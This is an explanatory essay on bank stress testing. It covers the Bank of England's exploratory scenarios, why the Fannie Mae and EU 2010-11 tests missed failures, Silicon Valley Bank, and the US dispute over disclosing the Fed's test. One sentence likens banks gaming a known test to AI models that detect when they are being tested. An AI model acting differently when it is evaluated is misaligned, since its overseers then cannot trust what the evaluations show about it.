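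The Bank of England launched its own version, the system-wide exploratory scenario, in June 2023, and describes it as the first exercise of its kind in the world (Bank of England, 2024). Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. The scenario covered only ten working days. In it, geopolitical tensions cause a sudden shock. The yield on British government bonds (gilts) rises by 1.15 percentage points, the extra yield on good-quality corporate bonds rises by 1.3 points, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

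In the first round, the firms calculated their losses day by day and explained what they would do. The Bank of England added up their planned sales and purchases and compared what firms expected of one another. It then made the scenario more severe where the answers suggested problems, with a larger fall in corporate bond prices and tighter lending. It asked the firms whether they would change their plans.

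More than half of the fund managers thought they could raise urgent cash through extra repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower hands over bonds as security. But over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money, but after the hedge fund's default they were wary of lending to anyone who might default next. The funds' plans and the banks' caution each looked reasonable in isolation, so a test of either group alone would probably have found nothing wrong.

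Corporate bonds were the weakest point. Falling gilt prices caused losses at liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowed money to help pension schemes match their future payments. The LDI funds then asked the schemes for £16.5 billion of new money, and many schemes had left instructions to sell particular assets at whatever price they could get. The schemes, along with insurers, banks and other funds, wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of good-quality sterling corporate bonds within days. Banks would take on only around £4 billion, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England concluded that the market could "jump to illiquidity", meaning that sellers would find buyers only after a rapid fall in prices.

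An earlier safety measure caused part of this pressure. After LDI funds were at the centre of the 2022 gilt market crisis, regulators made them hold larger buffers. In the exercise, these buffers helped to keep the gilt market working, but the funds rushed to refill them, and the pension schemes sold corporate bonds to pay for it. A regulator who looked only at the LDI funds would have seen an improvement and missed the effect on the corporate bond market.

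The exercise didn't produce a spiral like the one in the example of Banks A and B. The Bank of England found no evidence that the expected fall in corporate bond prices would cause many further sales. This is some evidence that simple rules exaggerate contagion. However, the scenario lasted only two weeks, included no large losses on bank loans, and began when many firms had unusually large reserves of cash and securities.

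### The cost, and why the results do not set capital requirements

The Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* took 17 months, from its launch in June 2023 to the final report in November 2024, to examine a two-week scenario. By then some of the results were out of date. Hedge funds had been net lenders in the gilt repo market at the starting date, but a year later they were net borrowers of around £50 billion. The Bank estimated that, if banks also cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10%, the same kind of shock could now cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the original figure.

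A second exercise, launched in December 2025, concerns private markets, where firms such as Apollo and Blackstone lend to or buy companies without using public exchanges. It aims to explore how a stylised shock would affect these firms and related credit markets, according to the Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026). The scenario is a five-year global recession in which interest rates reach 7% and British shares fall by 35%, according to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行將對私人市場開展壓力測試*, a Chinese-language report based on Bloomberg's. The Business Times' *BOE unveils doomsday scenario for private markets stress test* (2026) reports that there are 46 participants and that the final report is due in 2027. Lyon's *Private credit firms draft in City advisers* (2026) reports that the firms may bring in outside advisers because of the amount of work involved.

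Neither exercise sets anyone's capital requirement. The first was explicitly not a test of individual firms, and according to 信報財經新聞, the Bank of England will publish only combined results from the second. Many of the participants are not banks, so bank capital rules don't apply to them. For the banks, the results depend too much on the starting date, on officials' adjustments and on what firms say they would do to be used for setting requirements. If a bank's capital requirement depended on its answers, it would have a strong reason to promise that it would keep lending and sell nothing, which would make the exercise less useful because it relies on candid answers.

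A stress test that calculates only losses doesn't settle which bank should hold more capital against forced sales. In the forced-sale example, Bank B's loss depends on Bank A's capital, which Bank B can neither see nor control. A supervisor could require more capital from Bank B because it is exposed, or from Bank A because its sales would do the damage. Cont and Schaanning nevertheless want supervisors to include forced sales when they judge whether banks have enough capital, and to tell each bank how exposed it is through other banks' holdings. The second proposal is easier to adopt, since a rough estimate can help a bank choose its investments even if the estimate is too uncertain to set a capital requirement.

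Contagion also has remedies other than more capital. The Bank of England has prepared a facility to lend directly to eligible non-bank firms if the gilt market stops working, so that they can raise cash without selling their bonds.

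## What the record shows: tests that helped and tests that missed the danger

Before the crisis, US regulators had based one capital requirement on a stress test. It applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two private companies with public charters that buy and guarantee home loans. Both passed the test every quarter from late 2002 to June 2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

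### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A 1992 law required a new supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to make sure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could survive ten years of severe conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the stress test. When it came into force in 2002, three prominent economists concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business, to find out why the test missed the danger.

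The scenario was coherent, because OFHEO copied its house prices from a real slump in Texas and neighbouring states between 1984 and 1993. But its prices fell only 11% from their peak, compared with 18% nationwide in the later crisis. They also rose 2% over the scenario's first two and a half years. Mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years, so the scenario kept house prices up when new loans were most vulnerable.

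OFHEO also estimated the loss model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In those data, a loan for more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as a loan for less than 60%. By the end of 2008 it was 16 times as likely. Frame and colleagues ran the old model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates to isolate the model's own errors. For the end of 2007, it still predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2% did.

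The next table shows when the test would have called for more capital against these mortgages than the fixed legal minimum of 0.45%.

| Loss model | With OFHEO's house prices | With the house prices of the actual crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 |
| Updated every quarter | Q4 2007 | About the start of 2007 |
| Updated, with local unemployment, credit scores and other data | Q2 2007 | By Q3 2006 |

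A better scenario would have given supervisors nine more months of warning, and a better loss model would have given them fifteen more. With both, they would have had at least two years.

Even the best version of the test would have shown the companies as healthy until 2006. The test covered only the loans they already had, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the calculation implies that the companies could have survived the same crash two years earlier with no capital, which Frame and colleagues consider implausible. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO not to include future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

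OFHEO also had reasons not to change the test. It had to publish every equation and consult the public on any change, and it depended on Congress for its yearly budget. The two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. A supervisor in that position would hesitate to make a change that raised the companies' capital requirements.

### Why the 2009 test calmed investors

The adverse scenario in SCAP, the US test of 2009, was also a poor forecast. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% for 2009, but the actual figure was 9.3%. It also assumed that house prices would fall 22% that year, and they fell far less. The test is still the best-known success of the method because investors learned something from it and regained some confidence in the banks.

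Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, looked for evidence of this in share prices. They first estimated how each bank's shares normally moved with an index of financial companies, then calculated

Abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × return on the index)

where a and b come from the year before the crisis. If a is zero, b is 1.2 and the index rises by 5%, the bank's shares should rise by 6%. If they rise by 10%, the abnormal return is 4%, which probably reflects news about that bank.

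One study compared nine banks that turned out to need capital with nine that did not. The announcement of the 2009 US test on 10 February had no clear effect. Between 23 and 25 February, the Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital, and the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise banks. Shares in the nine weaker banks then rose sharply compared with the index, and the cost of insuring their debt fell. Prices for the other nine hardly reacted. Investors had apparently worked out which banks were weak more than two months before the results.

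Investors had not worked out how weak the weaker banks were before the Fed published its stress test results in May 2009. After allowing for what investors had expected, Peristiani and colleagues found that banks with larger capital needs did worse on the stock market when the results came out. However, this evidence comes from only 18 banks, and they estimated investors' expectations from how each bank's shares reacted in February. If that reaction partly reflected something else, such as relief about nationalisation, the measured effect of the results could be wrong.

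Evidence from later American tests suggests that the results contain useful information. Guerrieri and Modugno (2021) found that investors valued the announcements for what they implied about both dividends and banks' resilience.

The Treasury's promise of capital, which Judge considers critical to the test's rigour, probably mattered at least as much as the results. Without it, the news that ten of the 19 banks needed more capital might have caused a run on those ten. No bank used the programme set up to provide this capital, although the car lender GMAC received more public money through another programme. Investors got both the results and the promise within three months, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed to the recovery in confidence.

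### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European supervisors had no comparable fund. In July 2010 they published results for 91 banks. In the adverse scenario, the EU economy did not grow in 2010 and shrank by 0.4% in 2011, according to the Committee of European Banking Supervisors' *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010). The actual decline in 2009 had been 4.2%. The banks lost €566 billion in the scenario but expected almost exactly as much operating income, as the BIS's *EU bank stress tests* points out. Only seven banks fell below the threshold, and they needed €3.5 billion of capital in total.

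According to Retail Banker International's *Just 7 of 91 European banks failed*, the seven banks that failed were five Spanish savings banks, one German bank and one Greek bank. Both Irish banks in the test, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks' losses on property loans.

In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran its own test and hired an outside firm, BlackRock, to estimate the loan losses. The rescue programme had already set money aside for the banks. The central bank announced that four banks needed €24 billion. In the EU-wide test that July, the three Irish banks included had a combined capital ratio of 9.8% in the adverse scenario. The ratio would have been −0.1% without the capital added in 2011. Ireland's experience suggests that supervisors can report large losses once funding to cover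 them has been agreed.

The European Banking Authority's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) found that eight of 90 banks would fall below its 5% capital threshold, with a total shortfall of €2.5 billion. These figures understate what the test achieved, because banks raised about €50 billion in the first four months of 2011, partly to prepare for it. Twenty banks would have failed with the capital they held at the end of 2010.

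The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia's capital ratio fell from 12.1% to 10.4% in the stress test, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update*, and only eight banks did better. Less than 12 weeks later, Dexia was close to collapse. FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test* reported that Belgium agreed to pay €4 billion for the bank's Belgian arm.

Dexia had invested almost a third of its balance sheet in risky government bonds and financed them largely with short-term loans. Both parts of this strategy fell outside the test. In 2010 supervisors reduced the value of government bonds only in banks' trading books, which contain securities they mean to sell soon. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained that banks held 90% of their government bonds outside those books. In 2011 banks also had to set aside more money for the bonds they meant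 to keep, but no government defaulted in the scenario. The European Banking Authority said this was in line with the EU's commitment to prevent any member state from defaulting. Six days after it published the results, eurozone leaders agreed that private owners of Greek bonds would take losses.

The test allowed for a rise in banks' borrowing costs but not for lenders refusing to renew their loans, which is what brought Dexia down.

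Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011) reported that the European Commission defended the test by saying that bond markets had deteriorated since July. This is a poor defence of a stress test, whose purpose is to find out what happens if conditions deteriorate. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, conceded that "we did not manage to reassure markets", especially because of the treatment of government debt, according to City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*.

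Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2014), in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, trace the mildness of the EBA's July 2011 test to the lack of a plan for banks that failed. Regulators who could not recapitalise a weak bank could not risk exposing it. In December 2011 the EBA set a higher standard and added a buffer for government bonds, and the capital need rose from €2.5 billion to €115 billion. The banks had not changed enough in five months to explain that increase.

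### Checking the assets first

A stress test starts from the bank's accounts, so it will be wrong if the bank has overstated what its loans are worth. In 2014 the ECB therefore had inspectors examine loan files and property valuations at 130 eurozone banks before it applied the stress scenario. They cut the value of the banks' assets by €48 billion and reclassified €136 billion of loans as non-performing, meaning the borrowers had stopped paying or probably would. The ECB then found that 25 banks were short of capital, by €25 billion in total, though 12 of them had already raised enough by the time it published the results.

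The ECB was about to take over supervision of these banks, so it had a reason to uncover old losses before anyone could blame it for them. National supervisors had done most of the checking in 2010 and 2011, when uncovering losses would have exposed their own mistakes.

But the scenario left out deflation, a gap much like the one in 2011. The ECB's vice-president said at the time that the bank did not expect deflation, but eurozone prices were falling by December. A central bank finds it awkward to publish a scenario in which it fails to prevent deflation, just as the EU found it awkward to publish one in which a member state defaulted.

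Later European tests have a mixed record. In the 2016 test, the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi ended the adverse scenario with negative capital, and Italy rescued it the next year. Spain's Banco Popular passed the same test but failed in June 2017 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. None of the 48 banks in the 2018 test fell below a major threshold, but the EU's auditors thought the test might have been too lenient, according to *EU's 2018 bank stress test too mild, spared weaker states* (Guarascio, 2019). The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) criticised the exclusion of some risky banks and found that the scenario did not guarantee a minimum severity in every country.

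### A comparison with share prices

Acharya and colleagues compared the official results with a much simpler test, which New York University's Volatility Laboratory (V-Lab) calculates from public data. Its scenario has only one variable: share prices fall by 40% in six months. Suppose a bank has debts of D and its shares are worth V in total. If the shares lose a fraction f of their value in the crisis, they will be worth (1 − f) × V, and the bank's assets at market prices will be D + (1 − f) × V. If the bank needs capital equal to a fraction k of its assets, then

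Shortfall = k × (D + (1 − f) × V) − (1 − f) × V

For European banks, Acharya and colleagues set k at 5.5%. They estimated f from each bank's average share-price fall on days when world share prices dropped by more than 2%. A bank whose shares fell by an average of 4% on such days would lose about 51% of its share value in the crisis. If it had debts of €950 billion and shares worth €50 billion, its shares would fall to €24.5 billion. It would need €53.6 billion of capital, so its shortfall would be about €29 billion.

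By V-Lab's measure, 53 of the banks in the 2011 test needed €886 billion, while their official shortfall was €1.2 billion. The V-Lab scenario was harsher and bank shares were already depressed, so the gap does not prove that the official figure was wrong by that amount. The ranking of the banks is more informative. In the six months after the test, the banks that V-Lab had judged riskiest tended to have the most volatile shares, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The official measure of a bank's risk, its average risk weight (risk-weighted assets divided by total assets), had a correlation of −0.14 with the later volatility, so it did not help distinguish risky banks from safe ones.

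This comparison somewhat favours V-Lab, because its estimates are based on share prices and are being judged against share prices. But other evidence also suggests that the risk weights were at fault. In an earlier version of the paper, Acharya, Engle and Pierret (2013) found that the losses projected in official tests matched the market-based estimates fairly well, and that both were related to the losses banks later suffered. The capital requirements, however, turned out to be too low. When Acharya and colleagues kept the EBA's projected losses but required capital of 5.5% of total assets, the shortfall of the 53 banks rose from €1.2 billion to €390 billion.

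Dexia is the clearest case. At the end of 2010 it had €17.0 billion of core capital and total assets of about €567 billion, but its risk-weighted assets were only €141 billion. Banks could give eurozone government bonds a risk weight of zero, whatever the state of the government's finances.

| Requirement | Capital needed | Dexia's surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of risk-weighted assets, as in the 2011 test | €7.0bn | +€10.0bn |
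| 9% of risk-weighted assets, as in December 2011 | €12.7bn | +€4.3bn |
| 5.5% of total assets | €31.2bn | −€14.2bn |

These figures leave out the scenario's losses and the extra buffer for government bonds that the EBA introduced in December. They show that a tougher threshold would not have made Dexia fail the test, because the risk weights left most of its assets out of the calculation. The weights may also have encouraged the investments. Acharya and colleagues cite research finding that banks short of capital bought risky government bonds because the rules required no capital against them.

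Supervisors still have reasons to use risk weights. A rule based only on total assets requires the same capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling restaurant, so it would push banks towards riskier lending. In the 2011 data, the official risk-weighted ratio was also slightly better than the ratio of capital to total assets at predicting which banks' shares would do worst. Acharya and colleagues recommend using both ratios along with market prices. *Comparative Macroprudential Stress Testing* (Barranca, 2024), a student project, repeated the comparison for 2011, extended it to 2016 and reached similar conclusions.

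The comparison complicates the case for replacing correlation estimates with scenarios. V-Lab estimates how each bank's shares move with the market on bad days, which is close to estimating a correlation. Its estimates ranked the banks' risk better than an official scenario with more than 70 variables. This was probably because share prices reflected investors' worries about a Greek default in 2011, which the authorities could not include in a scenario. Share prices would have been a poor guide in 2006, when investors were no more worried than anyone else.

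### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $210 billion of assets when it failed on 10 March 2023, and it had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018. The bank grew quickly and crossed the new threshold in 2021, but under the transition rules its first test would have come in 2024.

The bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the $91 billion of bonds that it planned to keep until they matured were worth about $76 billion. The $15 billion difference was almost as large as the bank's capital of $16 billion.

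The Fed's main scenarios for 2022, 2023 and 2024 all had low or falling interest rates, under which Silicon Valley Bank's bonds would have held their value or gained. The bank was in much the same position as Bank A in the earlier example, which passes a recession with falling rates and fails one with rising rates.

A scenario with rising rates might still have missed the problem. Under accounting rules, a bank does not deduct losses on bonds it intends to keep until they mature, and a bank of this size could also leave unrealised losses on its other bonds out of its CET1 capital. The test would have shown lower profits, because the bank would have paid depositors more while its bonds paid the same. But the $15 billion would not have appeared in the CET1 ratio.

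The bank had to take the loss only because depositors withdrew their money. Most had far more in their accounts than the $250,000 the government insures, and many were technology companies that shared the same investors and advisers. On 8 March the bank announced it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion. The Fed's capital test does not include withdrawals on this scale, so the bank could have passed it and still failed.

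The bank's managers had seen part of the danger, because their own calculations showed that higher interest rates would hurt its income. In 2022 they changed an assumption about how long depositors would stay, which made the risk look smaller.

### Four causes of failure

These cases involve four different faults, and most involve more than one.

| | Wrong scenario | Wrong loss model or capital measure | Missing channel | Unwillingness to publish bad news |
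|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | House prices rose at first | Loan data from 1979–97 | New loans left out | Possible |
| EU test, 2010 | Almost no recession | Irish property losses too low | Lenders and depositors leaving | Likely |
| EU test, 2011 | No government default | Zero risk weights | Lenders leaving | Likely |
| Silicon Valley Bank, if tested | Falling interest rates | Bond losses left out of capital | Depositors leaving | No sign of it |

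A wrong scenario is the easiest fault to correct. A supervisor can add a second scenario within a year, and outsiders can see what is missing from the first, as many did with the Greek default in 2011. A wrong loss model is harder to spot from outside, but supervisors can find it by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones every quarter. OFHEO could have done this from 2002, but the early errors were small, so the comparison would have given a clear warning only after defaults began to rise.

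Neither correction would have saved Dexia or Silicon Valley Bank from a run. A harsher scenario could have revealed their bond losses, and they might have raised capital in time. But the scenario could not have shown how large a loss would make lenders and depositors leave. That depends on what each of them expects the others to do, and loss models estimated from past recessions don't include those expectations.

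Unwillingness to publish bad news can cause the other three faults. An authority that cannot cope with a bad result has a reason to choose a mild scenario, accept a bank's optimistic estimates and leave out whatever would be embarrassing. These choices later look like honest technical mistakes. Better economics will not fix this, because before the test begins the authority needs money for the banks that fail and enough independence to report the failures.

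The evidence suggests this explanation but doesn't prove it. The tests backed by funds to cover shortfalls, in the United States in 2009 and Ireland in 2011, found large shortfalls, while the EU-wide tests without such funds found small ones. But the American and Irish authorities were also already in crisis, so they may have had more losses to find.

### What years without a crisis prove

No large American bank that had been through the Fed's tests failed in the 17 years between the first one, in 2009, and late 2026. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because severe banking crises are rare even without stress tests. Suppose a country would have a 4% chance of a crisis each year without tests, and that tests cut this to 2%. The chance of 17 years without a crisis is then

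- with effective tests: 0.98¹⁷ = 71%
- with useless tests: 0.96¹⁷ = 50%

Someone who initially thought the tests were 50% likely to be effective should raise that probability only to 71 / (71 + 50), or about 59%. Even that is too high, because regulators also raised ordinary capital requirements over the same years, and the higher requirements could have prevented a crisis on their own.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed 24 quarterly tests in a row, but those passes were closer to one piece of evidence than to 24. Every test used the same loss model and the same scenario, so if one was wrong, the others probably were too.

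The record is also one-sided. A bank's collapse after passing a test is widely reported. But if a test makes a sound bank hold capital it never needs, the bank makes fewer loans, and no one can identify the loans it would have made. A list of famous failures therefore cannot show whether the tests are too mild on average.

A severe recession would be much better evidence, and the pandemic of 2020 looked like one. In February the Fed had published a scenario with unemployment of 10%, and in April actual unemployment reached 14.8%. The large banks stayed solvent and kept lending, including to companies that suddenly drew on their credit lines. They had entered the year with far more capital than in 2007, partly because of the stress tests.

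But the losses that the tests are designed to measure did not occur. Congress passed a support package of about $2 trillion in March 2020, many borrowers could postpone their payments, and the Fed lent on a huge scale and bought corporate bonds. Share prices recovered within months. House prices rose by about 10% over the year, whereas in the February scenario they fell by 28%. Banks set aside large sums for bad loans in the first half of the year and later released much of the money. Because the government supported borrowers, the episode provides little evidence of how the banks would have fared in a recession without that support.

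In June 2020 the Fed supplemented its February scenario with an analysis of three possible paths for the pandemic, with unemployment peaking at between 15.6% and 19.5%. In these scenarios, the banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.0% to between 9.5% and 7.7%, and several banks came close to their minimum requirements. The Fed suspended share buybacks and capped dividends at all the large banks. It did not publish results for individual banks, so investors could not tell which ones were close to the minimum.

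## When banks know the test: predictability, secrecy and the 2026 US reform

A run of passes is also weaker evidence if the banks knew roughly what was coming. The main American scenario has always been a deep recession, and a bank can prepare for that recession without becoming much safer in any other crisis. AI models that detect when they are being tested pose a similar problem. Since late 2024, American banks and regulators have argued over how much more the Federal Reserve should disclose about the test.

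### How a known test loses information

Suppose banks can make two kinds of loan, X and Y, and each would lose 10% in the supervisor's test recession. The supervisor's loss model is right on average, but it projects a loss of 7% on X and 13% on Y. A bank with $100 billion of loans keeps enough capital to cover the projected loss plus $2 billion. The table compares a bank that divides its lending equally between X and Y with one that has learned the model's projections and makes only X loans.

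| $ billion | Half X, half Y | Only X |
|---|---|---|
| Loss projected in the test | 10 | 7 |
| Capital | 12 | 9 |
| Actual loss in the recession | 10 | 10 |
| Loss in a slump that costs X loans 18% and leaves Y unharmed | 9 | 18 |

The bank with both kinds of loan survives both events. The bank with only X loans has $3 billion less capital, although the recession would hurt it just as much, and it fails in both. The loss model's two errors cancel out only if banks don't choose their loans to exploit them.

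If every bank makes the same choice, a slump in X becomes a common cause of failure for all of them. Before that choice, each would have lost $9 billion in the slump and survived. Banks probably wouldn't make only X loans, because competition would push down the interest they earn on them.

In the late 2010s, some banks exploited the American test without seeing the Fed's equations, according to a speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor and former vice chair for supervision (Barr (2025), *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). They bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But a bank would have had to keep renewing them, and the price would have become prohibitive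 as a real recession approached. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice. Barr used the example to argue against telling banks more about the test, but it also shows the limits of secrecy, because the banks needed to know only that the scenario would be a deep recession.

Published capital rules can have the same effect, as the zero risk weight on eurozone government bonds did for banks such as Dexia.

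### Evidence that the results became predictable

*Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, by Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), compares the published results for 18 banks in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. They matched each bank's projected dollar loss on each type of loan with the figure for the year before. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014.

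These figures partly reflect bank size, since a bank with ten times as many mortgages as another will usually have a much larger mortgage loss every year. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, are a better guide to whether investors learned anything new from a test.

| Correlation of loss rates | 2012–13 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Commercial property | 0.80 | 0.88 |
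| First mortgages | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Company loans | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Second mortgages | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Loss rates were much less predictable than dollar losses. Their year-to-year correlation rose for every type of loan, but two comparisons are too few to establish a trend. Trading losses were surprisingly stable, given how quickly trading positions change. Among the six banks with figures for all three years, 2013 trading losses accounted for 87% of the variation in 2014 trading losses.

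In 2014 the Fed also published results for a second, milder scenario. The two scenarios hurt banks in much the same way, even though each contained 252 numbers that could have been varied. For the average bank, a straight line through its loss rates in the two scenarios accounted for 96% of the variation between types of loan. Bank of America's losses were a little over 25% higher in the severe scenario, with little difference between types of loan. Glasserman and Tangirala suspected that the testing process had produced this pattern, since real loan losses should respond to shocks in a more complicated way. The comparison covered only loans, so it would not have revealed a weakness like the one in Bank A's bonds in the earlier example. But it suggests that a second scenario adds little if it is only a weaker version of the first.

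Share prices gave some further support. On the day after the 2014 results, the banks' abnormal returns had a correlation of only 0.12 with their projected loss rates. If the results had contained bad news about the banks with high losses, the correlation should have been negative. However, the comparison covered only 17 banks, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the Fed announced its decisions on dividends at the same time. Guerrieri and Modugno found evidence to the contrary.

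Predictable results can be harmless. A bank that makes the same loans every year should get much the same result, and Glasserman and Tangirala accepted that preparing for a test has value even when the outcome is predictable. But they worried that banks would optimise for one hurdle and take on new risks that were harder to detect. They suggested making the two scenarios differ in kind, adding many more scenarios, or including banks' effects on one another.

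### The case for secrecy, and what it costs

Fed governor Barr compared full disclosure to "handing out the questions to the test in advance". A real crisis will differ from what banks have prepared for, so a test that surprises them is a better guide to how they would cope. Secrecy also gives banks a reason to study their own risks. Barr's *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) warned of a "model monoculture", in which banks study the Fed's loss models instead and fewer people look for dangers that the Fed has missed.

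But a bank that cannot predict its result may become too cautious. Suppose it is considering $10 billion of a new kind of loan that would lose 10% in a recession, and it does not know whether the Fed will project 7% or 13%. If a bad result would force it to cut its dividend, it may set aside $1.3 billion instead of $1 billion. It may then decide not to lend, even if the loans would have been good for the bank and its customers.

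Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams analysed this trade-off in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023). In their theoretical model, banks game a test they know and invest too little in useful assets when the test is secret. The regulator can reduce this excessive caution by making the secret test easier to pass. Even then, revealing some information about the test may be better, for example if a capital shortfall would not be very costly.

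Part of the American dispute is about the same extra capital, which banks hold above the required level partly because they might do badly in the next test. Barr expects them to reduce this margin once the test becomes routine, and thinks that will make them less safe. Banks see the margin as money they could have lent or paid to shareholders.

### The case for disclosure

Since 2020 the test has helped set each bank's capital requirement through the stress capital buffer. It therefore works much like a regulation, which American agencies normally have to publish in draft and consider comments on before it takes effect. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that capital requirements should not be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny", according to regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment, citing need for transparency* (2025).

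Criticism could also improve the loss models. The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for large banks, cites research showing that results can vary widely with the modelling assumptions. If so, outsiders can hardly judge a result without knowing the assumptions. When the Federal Reserve expanded its disclosures in 2019, it accepted that showing the public how sound its methods were could make the test more credible.

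Publishing every equation in the test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not lead to a better loss model. Banks have good reason to complain when a loss model is too harsh but little reason to point out that it is too mild. Barr fears that a regulator who keeps responding to such complaints will gradually ease the requirements. Independent economists could report where a model is too mild, but they lack the confidential loan data that the banks and the Fed have.

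The third argument is that banks need to plan. Banks complain that their requirements are volatile, and this can happen even though projected losses are so predictable. The buffer depends on the difference between losses and income, so a small percentage change in losses can change the buffer much more. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of $500 billion and, before tax, loses $30 billion in the test while earning $20 billion. Its capital ratio falls by 2 percentage points. If the projected losses rise by a tenth to $33 billion, the ratio falls by 2.6 points, a 30% larger drop.

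Critics of the reform consider some uncertainty desirable. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide", as Banking Dive reported. But a bank prepares for a crisis by facing uncertainty about what the crisis will be like. It learns little about its loans when its buffer changes because the Fed has adjusted an equation.

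### The lawsuit and the proposals of 2025

In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, which made agencies' rules easier to challenge. On 23 December the Federal Reserve promised to consult the public on major changes to the stress test (*Due to evolving legal landscape & changes in the framework*, 2024). Banking groups, including the Bank Policy Institute, sued the Fed before the end of the month, arguing that it should publish drafts of its loss models and scenarios for public comment. Bowman later regretted that the Board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*.

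In April 2025 the Federal Reserve Board proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. It also proposed that new buffers take effect in January instead of October, which would give banks three more months to adjust (Federal Reserve, 2025). In October 2025 it published its loss models and asked for comments on them, its rules for writing scenarios and the draft scenarios for 2026.

Barr voted against both packages. One of his objections was that the Fed had weakened its loss models as well as publishing them. He said that using the new models for loan, trading and operational losses in 2024 or 2025 would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. That is a large change, since the combined ratio fell by only 1.8 points in the 2025 test.

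Some of the changes concern links between losses. According to Barr, the new mortgage model no longer allows losses to vary by region. Suppose a bank has made two loans of $70,000, each on a $100,000 house, in different states. If prices fall by 50% in one state and 10% in the other, the first house is worth $20,000 less than its loan. A model that applies the average fall of 30% to both states projects no loss, because each house is still worth as much as its loan.

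The Board replied that changes to its income projections would largely offset the effect. Barr doubted the offset would last, because the new projections rely partly on the banks' own estimates, which gives banks a reason to be optimistic.

Barr also defended deliberately cautious loss models on the grounds that the test leaves out contagion. This is reasonable for the banking system as a whole, but the extra capital may end up at the wrong banks, as it may with a harsher scenario.

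Governor Barr dissented again when the Board froze the banks' buffers in February 2026. He said in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026) that the Fed should base the buffers on the banks' current risks. 鲍 reports that the large banks paid out record amounts in dividends and share buybacks after passing the June test.

### The rules of September 2026

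On 30 September 2026, the Fed's Board voted six to one to adopt the reform. The Fed must now invite comments every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its loss models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı* (2026). Banks will therefore see each scenario in draft before the Fed runs the test.

The Fed can prevent some last-minute gaming by its choice of dates. For the 2026 test, it used banks' trading positions from a week before it published the draft market shock, so no bank could rearrange those positions in response. This does not help with the loss models for ordinary loans, which change so slowly that a bank can use what it learns from them for years.

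The second market shock for banks with large trading operations makes a narrow hedge less useful, because only the worse result will count. Suppose a bank would lose $8 billion in one shock and $6 billion in the other, and it buys a contract that pays $5 billion in the first shock only. The contract would cut its projected loss to $3 billion if the first shock were the only one tested, but only to $6 billion when both are. The bank could buy a second contract against the other shock, but a bank covered against several different dangers is closer to being safe than one covered against a single danger.

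The Fed will not start averaging each bank's last two results until 2028, so that both come from loss models that have been through public comment. If Xₜ is the fall in a bank's capital ratio in year t, then

Average in year t = (Xₜ + Xₜ₋₁) / 2

Change from the year before = (Xₜ − Xₜ₋₂) / 2

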